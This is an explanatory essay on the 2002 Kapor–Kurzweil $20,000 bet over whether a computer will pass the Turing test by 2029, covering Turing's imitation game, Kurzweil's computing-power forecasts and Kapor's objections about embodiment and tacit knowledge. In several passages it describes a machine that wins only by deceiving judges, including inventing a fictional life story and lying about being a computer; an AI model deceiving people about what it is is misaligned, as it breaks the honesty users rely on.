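# Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI and his Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor

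## The bet and the test behind it

In 2002 the American technologists Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil predicted that one would, and Kapor bet against it. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with hidden humans and a machine and try to tell which is which. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that defends civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

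Kurzweil is an inventor, entrepreneur and author who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1960s. He first linked the year 2029 to the Turing test in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kapor founded Lotus Development, which made the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, and by 2002 was investing in young companies. *By 2029 no computer will have passed the Turing Test* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) contains an essay by each man arguing his side, followed by several pages of rules. The title is Kapor's prediction, so he is listed as the "predictor" and Kurzweil as the "challenger", although the forecast in dispute was originally Kurzweil's. Kapor thought it impossible to foresee when, or even if, a machine would fool a human judge, and he bet that none would by 2029.

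### Stakes, host and deadline

The bet is number 1 on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future that belongs to the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes thinking on a scale of 10,000 years. Stewart Brand, who founded the early online community the Well, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, started Long Bets in the spring of 2002. They thought that people made most predictions with nothing at stake and nobody went back to check them, and that putting names and money on the record would make people more careful. By September 2002 the site had published eleven bets, most of them at the minimum stake of $1,000 a side. *Wanna Bet?* (Harmon, 2002) listed the one between Kapor and Kurzweil as the biggest so far.

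Each man put up $10,000, which is why *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the *Wired* feature that introduced Long Bets, gives the stake as $10,000 and not $20,000. Long Bets treats the stakes as a donation to the Long Now Foundation, which invests them for the life of the bet. Half of the growth pays for running the service and the rest stays in the pot, so the winner's charity may receive a good deal more than $20,000. The foundation cannot legally guarantee that the money will reach that charity, though it has an obvious interest in seeing that it does. The foundation also decides who won, unless both bettors are alive at the end and agree on the winner.

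Odds on the site are always even, and there are no partial wins. Someone who was 60% sure of his side could therefore have put up $10,000 on the same terms as someone who was 99% sure. The essays are a better guide than the wager to how confident each man was.

The bet runs to December 31, 2029. The "by 2029" in its headline could mean before 2029 begins, but under the last clause of the rules, Kurzweil wins if a computer passes "prior to the end of the year 2029". The rules also provide for a final round of testing during that year. Kurzweil therefore has up to a year longer than a strict reading of the headline would allow, which could decide the outcome because the field changes from month to month.

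### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed what is now called the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), though he never used that name. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a question about a game. He argued that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

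The imitation game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which one is the man. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear the other players' voices. A tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while B tries to help. Turing thought B's best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though it would not help much, since A can also insist that he is the woman.

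Then a machine takes A's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine therefore has to deceive as well as a man does when he pretends to be a woman, but it does not have to fool everybody or any fixed share of interrogators. Later in the same paper, Turing restated the game with a computer as A and a man as B. This is closer to the version most people now have in mind, in which a machine and a human both present themselves as human. Turing did not comment on the change, and scholars have argued ever since about which version he meant.

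Turing limited the test to text to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine would not be penalized for its appearance. The interrogator may raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving the answer as 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but occasional mistakes like this could help a machine seem human.

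Turing did take up a related objection, that the game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose the game for that reason alone. Turing called this objection very strong, but he replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can be built that plays the game well. His reply concedes that a failure may show only that the machine is a poor mimic, though a pass still counts in its favor.

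Turing left much of his test's procedure open. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the rules that Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor, gives as examples the length of the interrogation and the sophistication of the judge and the human foils, the people whom the judges interview alongside the machine. Turing also left open the number of rounds and the error rate that would count as a pass. These gaps did little harm to his argument, because he was asking whether there are *imaginable* computers that would do well, and he explicitly set aside the suggestion of gathering interrogators and collecting statistics on the machines of his day. But a wager needs details such as a time limit, and Kurzweil later recalled that he and Kapor took months of discussion to agree on their terms, including the definitions of a machine and a human.

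Turing gave figures for the game only in a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also guessed that these computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹. Turing measured storage by the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which gives a figure in bits, so this is about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer he used for comparison had about 165,000 bits, roughly 6,000 times less.

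Turing's 70% figure was a prediction that machines would fool interrogators of no special skill in three out of ten very short conversations. Interrogators who are right 70% of the time still do clearly better than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. Turing offered the figure as a conjecture about progress, not as a pass mark. His actual criterion was the comparison with a human player, which sets a different standard.

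Organizers have nonetheless used Turing's forecast as a pass mark. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* recounts that the program convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations, against a threshold of 30%. The chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old boy writing in a second language, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its odd replies. Even if the university was right, the program passed about fourteen years after the date in Turing's forecast.

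People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he declined the congratulations. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, objected that the program's persona as a boy effectively restricted the conversation, and that naïve judges are easy to fool in five minutes. The bet's interviews last two hours each. He also published his own chat with the program, which could not say how many marbles were in a bowl after two were added to the two already there, and kept asking where he lived after he had told it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published after he made the bet, he had predicted a period of premature claims that informed observers, probably including himself, would debunk. To his credit, he held to the stricter test when the looser one would have favored him.

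### Three questions in one wager

The bet did not use two terms from the current debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and large language model. AGI is a common name for human-level AI, though definitions vary. In an email that Marcus (2024) published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil defines it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. Large language models, which did not exist in 2002, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them.

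Discussions of Kurzweil's forecast tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine will pass the test under the bet's rules by the end of 2029, whether AI will reach human level by 2029, and whether Kurzweil's reasons for choosing that date were correct.

The $20,000 depends only on whether a computer satisfies the judges under the procedure that Kurzweil and Kapor wrote down. Newspaper headlines, laboratory experiments with shorter conversations, and a general feeling that machines have become very clever do not count.

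Human-level AI is a larger matter than passing the test, but the bet connects the two. Under Kurzweil and Kapor's rules, a computer demonstrates human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. Kurzweil argued in his essay that no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test. If he is right, a pass would be strong evidence of human-level AI; otherwise, a machine might talk like a person for two hours and still be unable to do much of the work that educated people do. Kurzweil has also named the two milestones separately, telling the radio program Science Friday in 2024 that he had predicted in 1999 that computers would reach both the Turing test and AGI by 2029.

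A machine could also match an educated person at every cognitive task and still fail the test. To pass, it has to hide that it is a machine, and Kurzweil acknowledges in his essay that it will need a fictional life story, since an honest account of its origins would give it away. If it would not lie about being a computer, Kurzweil would lose the bet. He would also lose if it answered too quickly or knew too much, a weakness of the test that Turing conceded in 1950.

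Kurzweil's forecast could come true in a way he did not expect, so its success would not by itself show that his reasons were sound. In 2002 he based his case on the exponential growth of computing power and on a project to work out, region by region, how the human brain operates, so that engineers could reproduce its methods in machines and then educate those machines. Kapor based his case on the importance of the body, the emotions and the large part of human knowledge that nobody writes down. A machine could pass the test in 2029 without anyone having reverse engineered the brain. It could also fail for a mundane reason to do with the rules, in which case Kapor would win without his argument about experience having been tested.

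Kelly's essay in the *Wired* feature describes an earlier wager that shows how much people can read into a result. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. They fell by almost half, Simon won, and in Kelly's account the outcome cast doubt on the whole idea of resource scarcity. But ten years of metal prices is weak evidence for or against a general theory of scarcity. The Long Bets rules partly address this problem by requiring every bettor to explain why he will be right, and by providing for a public examination of the original arguments when the bet ends, to see how well they match what happened. Kurzweil's argument begins with an estimate of how many operations the human brain performs per second.

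## How Kurzweil got from computing power to the year 2029

Kurzweil calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain around 2020. He then argued that by 2029 engineers would have learned enough about the brain's methods to make such a computer converse like a person. The choice of 2029 over, say, 2022 or 2045 depends on this software argument, for which he gave very few numbers, though he gave one for every step of the hardware calculation.

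### Counting the brain's operations

In his 2002 essay for the bet, Kurzweil multiplied three round figures. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each neuron has about 1,000 connections to other neurons, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second. Each connection is extremely slow compared with electronics, so almost all of the brain's power comes from 100 trillion connections working at the same time.

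Kurzweil (1992) had made the same calculation ten years earlier, with the same inputs and the same answer, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*. He estimated that the brain was about 150 million times faster than the Ricoh RN100, a specialized computer that simulated neurons directly in hardware and could process 128 million connections per second.

All three inputs are rough, and the method counts one connection's response to one signal as one calculation. The total is too low if the chemistry inside a neuron also contributes to thought, and too high if a machine could get the same results with fewer steps. Kurzweil leaned toward the second view. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he called the figure "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were one to three orders of magnitude lower, which puts them between 2 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵.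 By 2005 he had lowered his own estimate slightly. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his argument by a project that studies AI forecasts, reports that he put all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.

A thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power has a limited effect on Kurzweil's forecast because he expected computing power to double every year. At that rate, a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years and a thousandfold error by ten. If the lowest estimates are right, his date for matching the brain moves from 2020 to 2010. If the brain does a hundred times more computation than he thought, the date becomes about 2027, only two years before the bet's deadline.

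### From operations to a date

Kurzweil then estimated when people would be able to buy that much computing. He measured progress by price-performance, meaning computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. The speed of the world's fastest computer depends partly on how much its owner is willing to spend, but price-performance adjusts for spending.

Kurzweil set out the calculation most fully in 1999. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural computer chips could perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. He assumed that this speed would double every twelve months, which gives 23 doublings by 2020. Since 2²³ is about 8.4 million, the same money would then buy 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, close to his figure for the brain. For an ordinary $1,000 personal computer, the same method gave 2025, because general-purpose computing costs more per operation. He preferred the earlier date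 because he expected most computing to be neural by then.

That one book therefore gives several dates for hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as the brain. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach it around 2010 and thought that the idle computers on the internet, taken together, had already passed it. In his chapter on life in 2019, a device that matches the brain costs $4,000, but the book's table of contents gives the price as $1,000. At one doubling a year, that fourfold difference amounts to two years.

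The bet doesn't require the winning computer to be cheap, so Kurzweil could have used the supercomputer date. The $1,000 price marks the time when brain-scale computing becomes an ordinary purchase and many researchers can experiment with it.

The usual explanation for the doubling in 1999 was Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals (every year in his 1965 version, every two years in his 1975 revision). Kurzweil expected Moore's law to run out by about 2020, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms across, but he argued that the doubling would continue because the trend was older than the chip. In the 1992 column he traced it through the card-reading machines of the 1890 census, the relay computers of the 1940s, the vacuum tubes of the 1950s, and the transistors and integrated circuits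 that followed. Each technology had replaced the one before without breaking the trend.

Kurzweil listed several candidate technologies for computing after 2020, including chips with many layers of circuitry, computing with light or DNA, and carbon nanotube circuits. His side of the bet did not depend on any of them, because his 2002 essay predicted that ordinary silicon would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power before 2020.

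Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress compounds. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he compared the process to natural selection, in which evolution adopts a new capability and then uses it to produce the next one. In 1999 he had made the broader claim that any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially because it draws on its own growing order and on the chaos around it, both of which he called "essentially without limit".

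To support the broad version, Kurzweil charted milestones from the history of life and technology and found that they came faster and faster. Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter on Kurzweil's ideas, objects that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. The gap after an event from a thousand years ago can be at most a thousand years, so the gaps have to shrink as the list approaches today, whatever the actual pace of change. Kurzweil defends the chart by saying he found the same pattern in milestones chosen by fifteen sources. This would answer a charge that he had picked convenient events, but not Becker's objection, which applies to any list that ends in the present.

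The trend in computing has much better support, because it rests on the prices and speeds of actual machines. The main objection is that exponential growth always stops eventually. In a chapter of replies to critics in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) accepted that each technology levels off, but thought the ultimate limits of computation were too remote to matter in practice. One can doubt this and still accept his hardware forecast, because for the bet the trend only has to last into the 2020s.

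### How the hardware forecast has fared

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that one dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months, which is also the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. He puts the gain since 1959 at about 1.6 trillion times, or one doubling every 19 months, so exponential growth continued after 2005 and sped up slightly.

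Computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he had assumed in 1999, however. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it by about 262,000, or 23 times the gain he reports. If the 23 doublings he counted from 1997 take 16 months each, they take almost 31 years, and affordable hardware parity arrives around 2028 instead of 2020. This check is rough because it applies a later average to the whole period, but a 2028 date would leave almost none of the time he had allowed for software.

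His own chart of price-performance supports the same conclusion. Its scale ends at 10¹² computations per second for each 2023 dollar, so even a machine at the top would provide only 10¹⁵ for $1,000. That is a twentieth of the 2002 brain estimate, and adjusting for inflation since 1999 raises it only to about a tenth. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a skeptic's blog, was harsher. The blogger compared the promised $4,000 device (about $6,000 in 2019 money) with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion operations per second, roughly 1,800 times too few. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because a general-purpose desktop is a poor stand-in for the specialized neural hardware that Kurzweil had in mind, but he did miss the date for a cheap machine.

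For large machines he did much better. Kurzweil writes that by 2023 a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine could carry out about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is 1,300 times his 2002 estimate for the brain. That figure matches the 26 exaflops of "AI performance" that Google advertised for the A3 that year, which seems to be its source. Google was counting low-precision floating-point operations, the simple multiplications and additions that make up most of the work in a neural network, and the total was for a cluster with thousands of chips. A single A3 virtual machine has eight of these chips and performs something like 10¹⁶ such operations per second, which is close to Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

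A low-precision multiplication is a reasonable counterpart to a signal crossing one connection between neurons. On either reading, organizations that could afford a data center had passed Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power years before the 2029 deadline. A company entering a machine for the bet will not fail for lack of operations per second unless his estimate is far too low.

### The software argument

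Kurzweil held that human-level AI would require more than fast computers. In 1992 he wrote that raw speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, and that how these resources were organized mattered at least as much. According to AI Impacts, he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in his 2005 book. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he said that many observers accepted his forecast of about twenty years for the hardware, but that whether the software would exist was "more controversial".

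His solution in the 2002 essay was to reverse engineer the brain from increasingly detailed scans. The 1992 column describes two ways to do this. In the easier one, scientists scan parts of a brain to learn the general pattern of connections in each region, then design artificial neural networks that work in a similar way. They do not need the exact position of each nerve fiber. As an early example, Kurzweil cited an artificial retina chip from Synaptics that copied the layout of the retina and its first layer of visual processing.

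The harder way is to map one particular person's brain completely, including the strength of its connections, and re-create it in a computer. Kurzweil (2000) pointed out that this would require engineers to understand only the brain's local processes, not how it works overall. But the year in his example was 2035, too late for the bet. His argument for 2029 therefore depends on the first approach, which requires people to understand a good deal of what they copy.

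Kurzweil answered the objection that the brain is too complicated for this by arguing that its initial design has to fit in the genome. He put the information in that design at 23 million bytes, or about 3% of the whole human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 million bytes. In 1999 he had estimated that the connections of an adult brain hold about a million billion bits, more than five million times as much as the initial design. On these figures, nearly all of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and experience, and engineers would only have to reproduce the much smaller set of rules that starts the process.

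This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain's design is endlessly complicated, but it is much weaker as evidence that engineers will understand that design soon. A short set of instructions can be very hard to decipher, especially when living cells carry them out in an environment that supplies much of the information they leave out. A figure in bytes also doesn't indicate how many years the work will take.

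The last step was education. A newborn brain cannot pass a Turing test, and Kurzweil noted in 1992 that people spend at least a couple of decades learning before anyone considers them ready for most useful tasks. A machine could learn faster because, once it understood written language, it could read at electronic speed. Kurzweil expected it to get through the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. He also thought machines would share what they had learned far more easily than people can. He predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the 21st century. Kapor directed his objection about bodily experience at this step.

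According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil argued in 2005 that the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as quickly, and that working models of the brain would soon follow. AI Impacts object that he never measured the pace of software progress in years or compared it with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

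Kurzweil could calculate a date for hardware because he had a starting point (2 billion calculations per second in 1997), a finishing point (2 × 10¹⁶) and a rate of growth. For software he had at most the rate. The yearly doubling of scanner resolution does not show how many more doublings it will take before researchers understand how people hold a conversation. Their understanding may also not keep up with the data. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, was among those who disputed Kurzweil's claim that this understanding grows exponentially.

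Kurzweil answered critics who thought that software would lag behind. In 2005 he cited improvements in the price-performance of software, the productivity of programmers and the speed of algorithms. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and Kurzweil answered that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. Faster algorithms help, but they don't show how far software must progress to reach human-level AI.

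According to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of the 1999 book, Kurzweil expected scanners to be able to capture an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025. That would have left researchers only four to nine years before 2029 to make sense of the results and educate a machine. Kurzweil does not seem to have thought that they would finish by then. In his chapter on 2029, scientists have decoded many of the brain's specialized regions but fewer than half, and the work appears to be complete only in the chapter on 2099.

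He must therefore have expected a machine to pass the Turing test with a partial understanding of the brain. This is consistent with the 1999 book, where he wrote of many credible ways to reach human-level intelligence. One was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, until they could understand language and read for themselves. This is closer than brain scanning to how today's language models were developed. Having several routes makes it more likely that one of them works, but it also makes the year harder to derive, because he gave a measured rate of progress only for brain scanning.

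### How the date settled on 2029

Kurzweil first gave a range of dates in *Passing the Turing Test*, a passage from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He argued that there would be no single day on which a computer passed, and divided the process into four levels. At the first, computers match people in narrow areas such as chess or diagnosing illnesses, which he thought they were already doing. At the second, people come to rely on them for many of these tasks. At the third, one system arguably passes the full test, but experts dispute the method. He expected the first reports of this between 2000 and 2010, followed by decades of controversy. At the fourth, no reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that computers can pass.

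Kurzweil placed the fourth level "sometime between 2020 and 2070". He added that his prediction might turn out no better than Turing's, which he expected to be off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4. He also mentioned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI who had said he would admit he was wrong if a computer fooled him as the judge. Kurzweil thought this might well happen if Dreyfus lived long enough, and wrote that he would be willing to bet on it. He made his bet with Kapor twelve years later.

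In 1992 Kurzweil predicted that a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. He assumed that such machines would quadruple in power every 18 months, or double every nine. In a February 1993 column, *The virtual book revisited*, he recalled his date for processing power as 2019 and remarked that he should have said 2020 "so as not to imply such precision in these matters". By 1999 he had lengthened the doubling time to a year, and his date for matching the brain's speed was also 2020.

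In the same 1999 book, Kurzweil narrowed the 50-year range for the Turing test to a single year. In his description of 2019, people often report that a computer has passed, but knowledgeable observers agree that none has passed a valid test. By 2029, computers appear to be passing forms of the test that the authorities accept as valid, "although controversy on this point persists". This falls short of the fourth level of 1990, at which the controversy is over. Kurzweil set a stronger milestone in his 2005 book. According to AI Impacts, he expected computers to pass by the end of the 2020s, and took this to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans.

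| Year | Forecast for hardware | Forecast for the Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | – | Undisputed pass between 2020 and 2070 |
| 1992 | Personal neural computer matches the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019 | – |
| 1999 | $1,000 computer matches the brain around 2020; $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2029 | Apparently valid passes by 2029, with some controversy |
| 2002 | Ordinary silicon reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second before 2020 | Pass under the rules of the bet by the end of 2029 |
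| 2005 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s | Pass by the end of the 2020s |

Kurzweil told O'Keefe in 2013 that he had "consistently said 2029", which is true of his predictions from 1999 onward. The year is also near the early end of the range he gave in 1990.

The exact year may come partly from the layout of the 1999 book, whose chapters about the future describe 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first three are ten, twenty and thirty years after publication. Kurzweil judged that computers would not yet pass a valid test in 2019 and would be passing routinely in 2029. Read this way, he forecast that the first valid pass would come between 2019 and 2029, with 2029 as the latest date.

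Kurzweil also cut his hardware forecast without changing his date for the Turing test. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2029. By 2005 he expected it to buy only 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, 200 times less. He could reasonably argue that 10¹⁷ is still more than a brain needs. But if such a large cut didn't change the date, then hardware set only the earliest time a machine might pass, and the rest was his judgment about software.

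## Why Kapor bet against it, and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer would lack the experience and unwritten knowledge that people draw on when they talk, and that a good judge would notice. He did not dispute Kurzweil's figures for computing power. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, published the essay on April 9, 2002, together with Kurzweil's answer, *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002). The site billed the answer as Kurzweil's "final word".

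Kapor began by noting that a judge may ask about anything people can experience or imagine, including art, science, personal history and social life, and may look for unusual connections between them. He allowed that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. Harmon chose this passage to represent Kapor's side in 2002. IBM's Watson computer won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but that does little to settle the argument because Kapor had already allowed for it.

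Kapor also accepted that computers could be creative, but he thought they were unlikely to become creative enough to pass. This is a claim about probability, which suits a bet with a deadline. In his view, people who expect machines to catch up soon tend to underrate human beings. Some of his other arguments would apply to any deadline, such as his claim that the trouble lies in what a computer "cannot know".

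### Bodies, feelings and the smart judge

Kapor's first argument was that computers cannot have the experiences from which people build their memories and identities. People have bodies and learn about the world by perceiving it and acting in it, which he considered as important to experience as thinking. He held that emotion is at least as basic as thought and limits what a person can think. People are also conscious, can reflect on themselves and, in his view, have a spiritual side. Computers have no bodies, sense organs, feelings or awareness. Without human experiences, he concluded, a computer "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

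Kapor argues that machines lack human experience and that a judge can detect this lack from text alone. Someone can accept the first claim without the second. Only the second affects the bet, because a machine that felt nothing would still win the money for Kurzweil's foundation if the judges took it for a person.

Turing's 1950 paper opens with an example that shows the gap between the two claims. The interrogator first asks about the length of the player's hair. The player, a man posing as a woman, replies that his hair is shingled (cut short and tapered) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. He is describing a body he does not have, and the interrogator cannot check. Novelists do something similar when they write about wars they never fought in.

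Kapor could fairly answer that the man in Turing's game has hair and has spent his life among women, so he is altering experiences he has had, while a computer would have to make up all of them. One answer about hair is easy to invent, but a judge with two hours can ask how the haircut felt on the back of the neck, who cut it and what they talked about, then return to the subject an hour later. The argument therefore depends heavily on the judge's skill. Kapor has some influence over that, because *A Wager on the Turing Test* gives him or a person he names one of the three seats on the committee that selects the judges.

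Kurzweil replied that machines would have bodies too, in both real and virtual reality. He agreed that emotion is as basic as thought. He called perceiving and responding to emotion the most complex thing people do, so he expected it to be the main target of the effort to reverse engineer the brain. On consciousness, he distinguished what a conscious being can do, such as reflect on itself and model its relations with others, from whether there is any experience behind the behavior. Only the first matters for the Turing test, which measures performance.

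The distinction about consciousness is sound, and it answers Kapor's first claim for the purposes of the bet. The reply about bodies is weaker. A body in virtual reality does not get hungry or catch a cold unless someone programs it to, and Kurzweil did not explain how having one would help a machine talk about either. He may not have needed this reply. Turing doubted that a learning machine would need legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education is possible wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Her case is only partial support, since Keller had touch, taste, smell and a human body, but it shows that a person can write convincingly about a world she knows largely through other people's words.

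None of these replies refutes Kapor's second claim. He thought that living in a body leaves traces in how people talk, and that nobody can produce those traces without having lived that way. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether he was right, so someone has to build the machine and let judges question it.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Kapor also asked how a computer would acquire the knowledge it needs to pass. Kurzweil had proposed that machines would learn largely by reading scanned books and other printed matter. Kapor objected that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning builds on that experience. Most of what people know, especially about physical, perceptual and emotional life, is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words. Cyclists, for example, can rarely explain how they stay upright. Kapor reasoned that if people have never expressed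 this knowledge, a machine cannot get it from books.

Kapor granted that scanning a library might produce a machine he called an "idiot savant", an old and now offensive term for a person with an exceptional talent in one area and severe difficulties in others. But he thought a judge would easily recognize such a machine, because it would know an enormous number of facts but not the things everyone learns by living.

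Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument and accepted that most experience is not book learning. But he said machines with bodies would have plenty of opportunity to learn from direct contact with people, since dealing with people would be one of their main purposes. They could also watch a great deal of what he called "full immersion" human interaction over the web. This reply changes the plan instead of defending it, because the machine would no longer learn about human life only by reading.

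He then returned to the fictional life story that a machine would need. Even people find an invented past harder to defend than a real one, so he concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass a valid test, and wrote that this was what he was betting on. That requirement makes his side of the bet harder to win than the phrase "human-level AI" suggests, although the extra ability he had in mind is quite narrow. Keeping a false biography consistent for two hours takes a good memory and some care about contradictions. A machine could do this without being better than people at science or at running a company.

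### What text turned out to contain

Large language models test Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge more directly than any of his others, because he made a definite prediction about a machine educated by reading, and developers have since built machines that learn mainly that way. The models provide little evidence about whether machines can have experiences, since a fluent answer is compatible with either view. They are also a poor test of Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain, because their developers did not follow it.

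A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. To predict well, the model has to pick up patterns that aren't spelled out in any single sentence. For example, people rarely write that someone carrying a full cup of coffee slows down, but many stories include a character who edges across a room with a full cup, or who hurries and burns a hand. A model that has to predict how such scenes continue will come to treat full cups as likely to spill, even though nobody set out to teach it this.

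Kapor's argument is therefore weakest where it moves from "never directly expressed" to "not in books". People's writing can reflect knowledge that they never state, and a reader with enough text can recover a lot of it. A cyclist who can't explain balance may still describe wobbling at low speed, leaning into a bend, and the moment a parent let go of the saddle. The same is true of grief, embarrassment and hangovers, which people have written about a great deal.

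Language models now discuss all of these subjects fluently, including how they feel from the inside, and in short experimental conversations judges have often mistaken the models for people. This counts heavily against the "idiot savant" prediction. Kapor expected a machine trained on text to be weak on ordinary human life, but a modern chatbot gives advice about a family quarrel at least as readily as it solves equations. The advice may be bland or wrong, but it does not show the ignorance of everyday life that Kapor thought would give the machine away.

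Two features of these models make the test less clean. First, besides the books and printed matter that Kapor had in mind, their text includes huge amounts of informal writing from the web, such as forum posts in which strangers describe their symptoms and divorces, and much of this did not exist in 2002. Second, after the first stage of training, developers commonly use people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it, and many models also learn from images and sound. Kapor could fairly say that such a machine has had more than a library to learn from, which is close to what Kurzweil predicted about learning from human interaction. Still, most of the information language models have about bodily life came from words, and none of it came from living in a human body.

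Kurzweil did not predict this outcome accurately either. He accepted Kapor's objection and argued instead that embodied machines would learn among people. Learning from text went much further than his reply suggested, and he could have defended his original proposal more firmly.

Some of Kapor's case still holds. A machine's fluency about pain is no evidence that it feels pain. A model that describes how to ride a bicycle may be useless at controlling one, so tacit knowledge in the sense of bodily skill remains an obstacle for robots, though a text conversation does not test for it. The bet depends on whether a skilled and suspicious judge could still detect the machine's lack of human experience in two hours. Unlike an ordinary user who asks a chatbot for sympathy, a judge is trying to expose the machine, and can ask it to combine experiences that people seldom write about together or press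 for details that someone would remember only from having been there. Easy conversation about familiar feelings is weak evidence about how a machine would handle such questions.

Shin (2023), in *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, reported that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wanted a new test to replace Turing's. In his view, the old one shows nothing about whether a system understands what it is talking about. Kapor would presumably have agreed that imitation and understanding are different things. But he had bet that the difference would show up in the conversation, and Suleyman's complaint is serious only if a system could pass the test without understanding.

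If a machine does fail in 2029, readers will need the transcripts to tell whether it failed for the reason Kapor gave. It would support his argument if the judges caught the machine because it had no idea how wet socks feel, but not if they caught it because it never made a typing mistake.

### Whether the brain is a computer

Kurzweil's plan assumed that the brain's work is processing information, so a machine running the same processes would do the same work. Kapor replied that this was "an assumption, not a result", since nobody knew whether running algorithms on networks was enough to account for what people do when they are conscious. He pointed out that the endocrine system controls emotions through hormones, and that emotions regulate thought. He said the brain's interaction with this system was virtually unknown, so copying the neural networks alone might leave out something essential.

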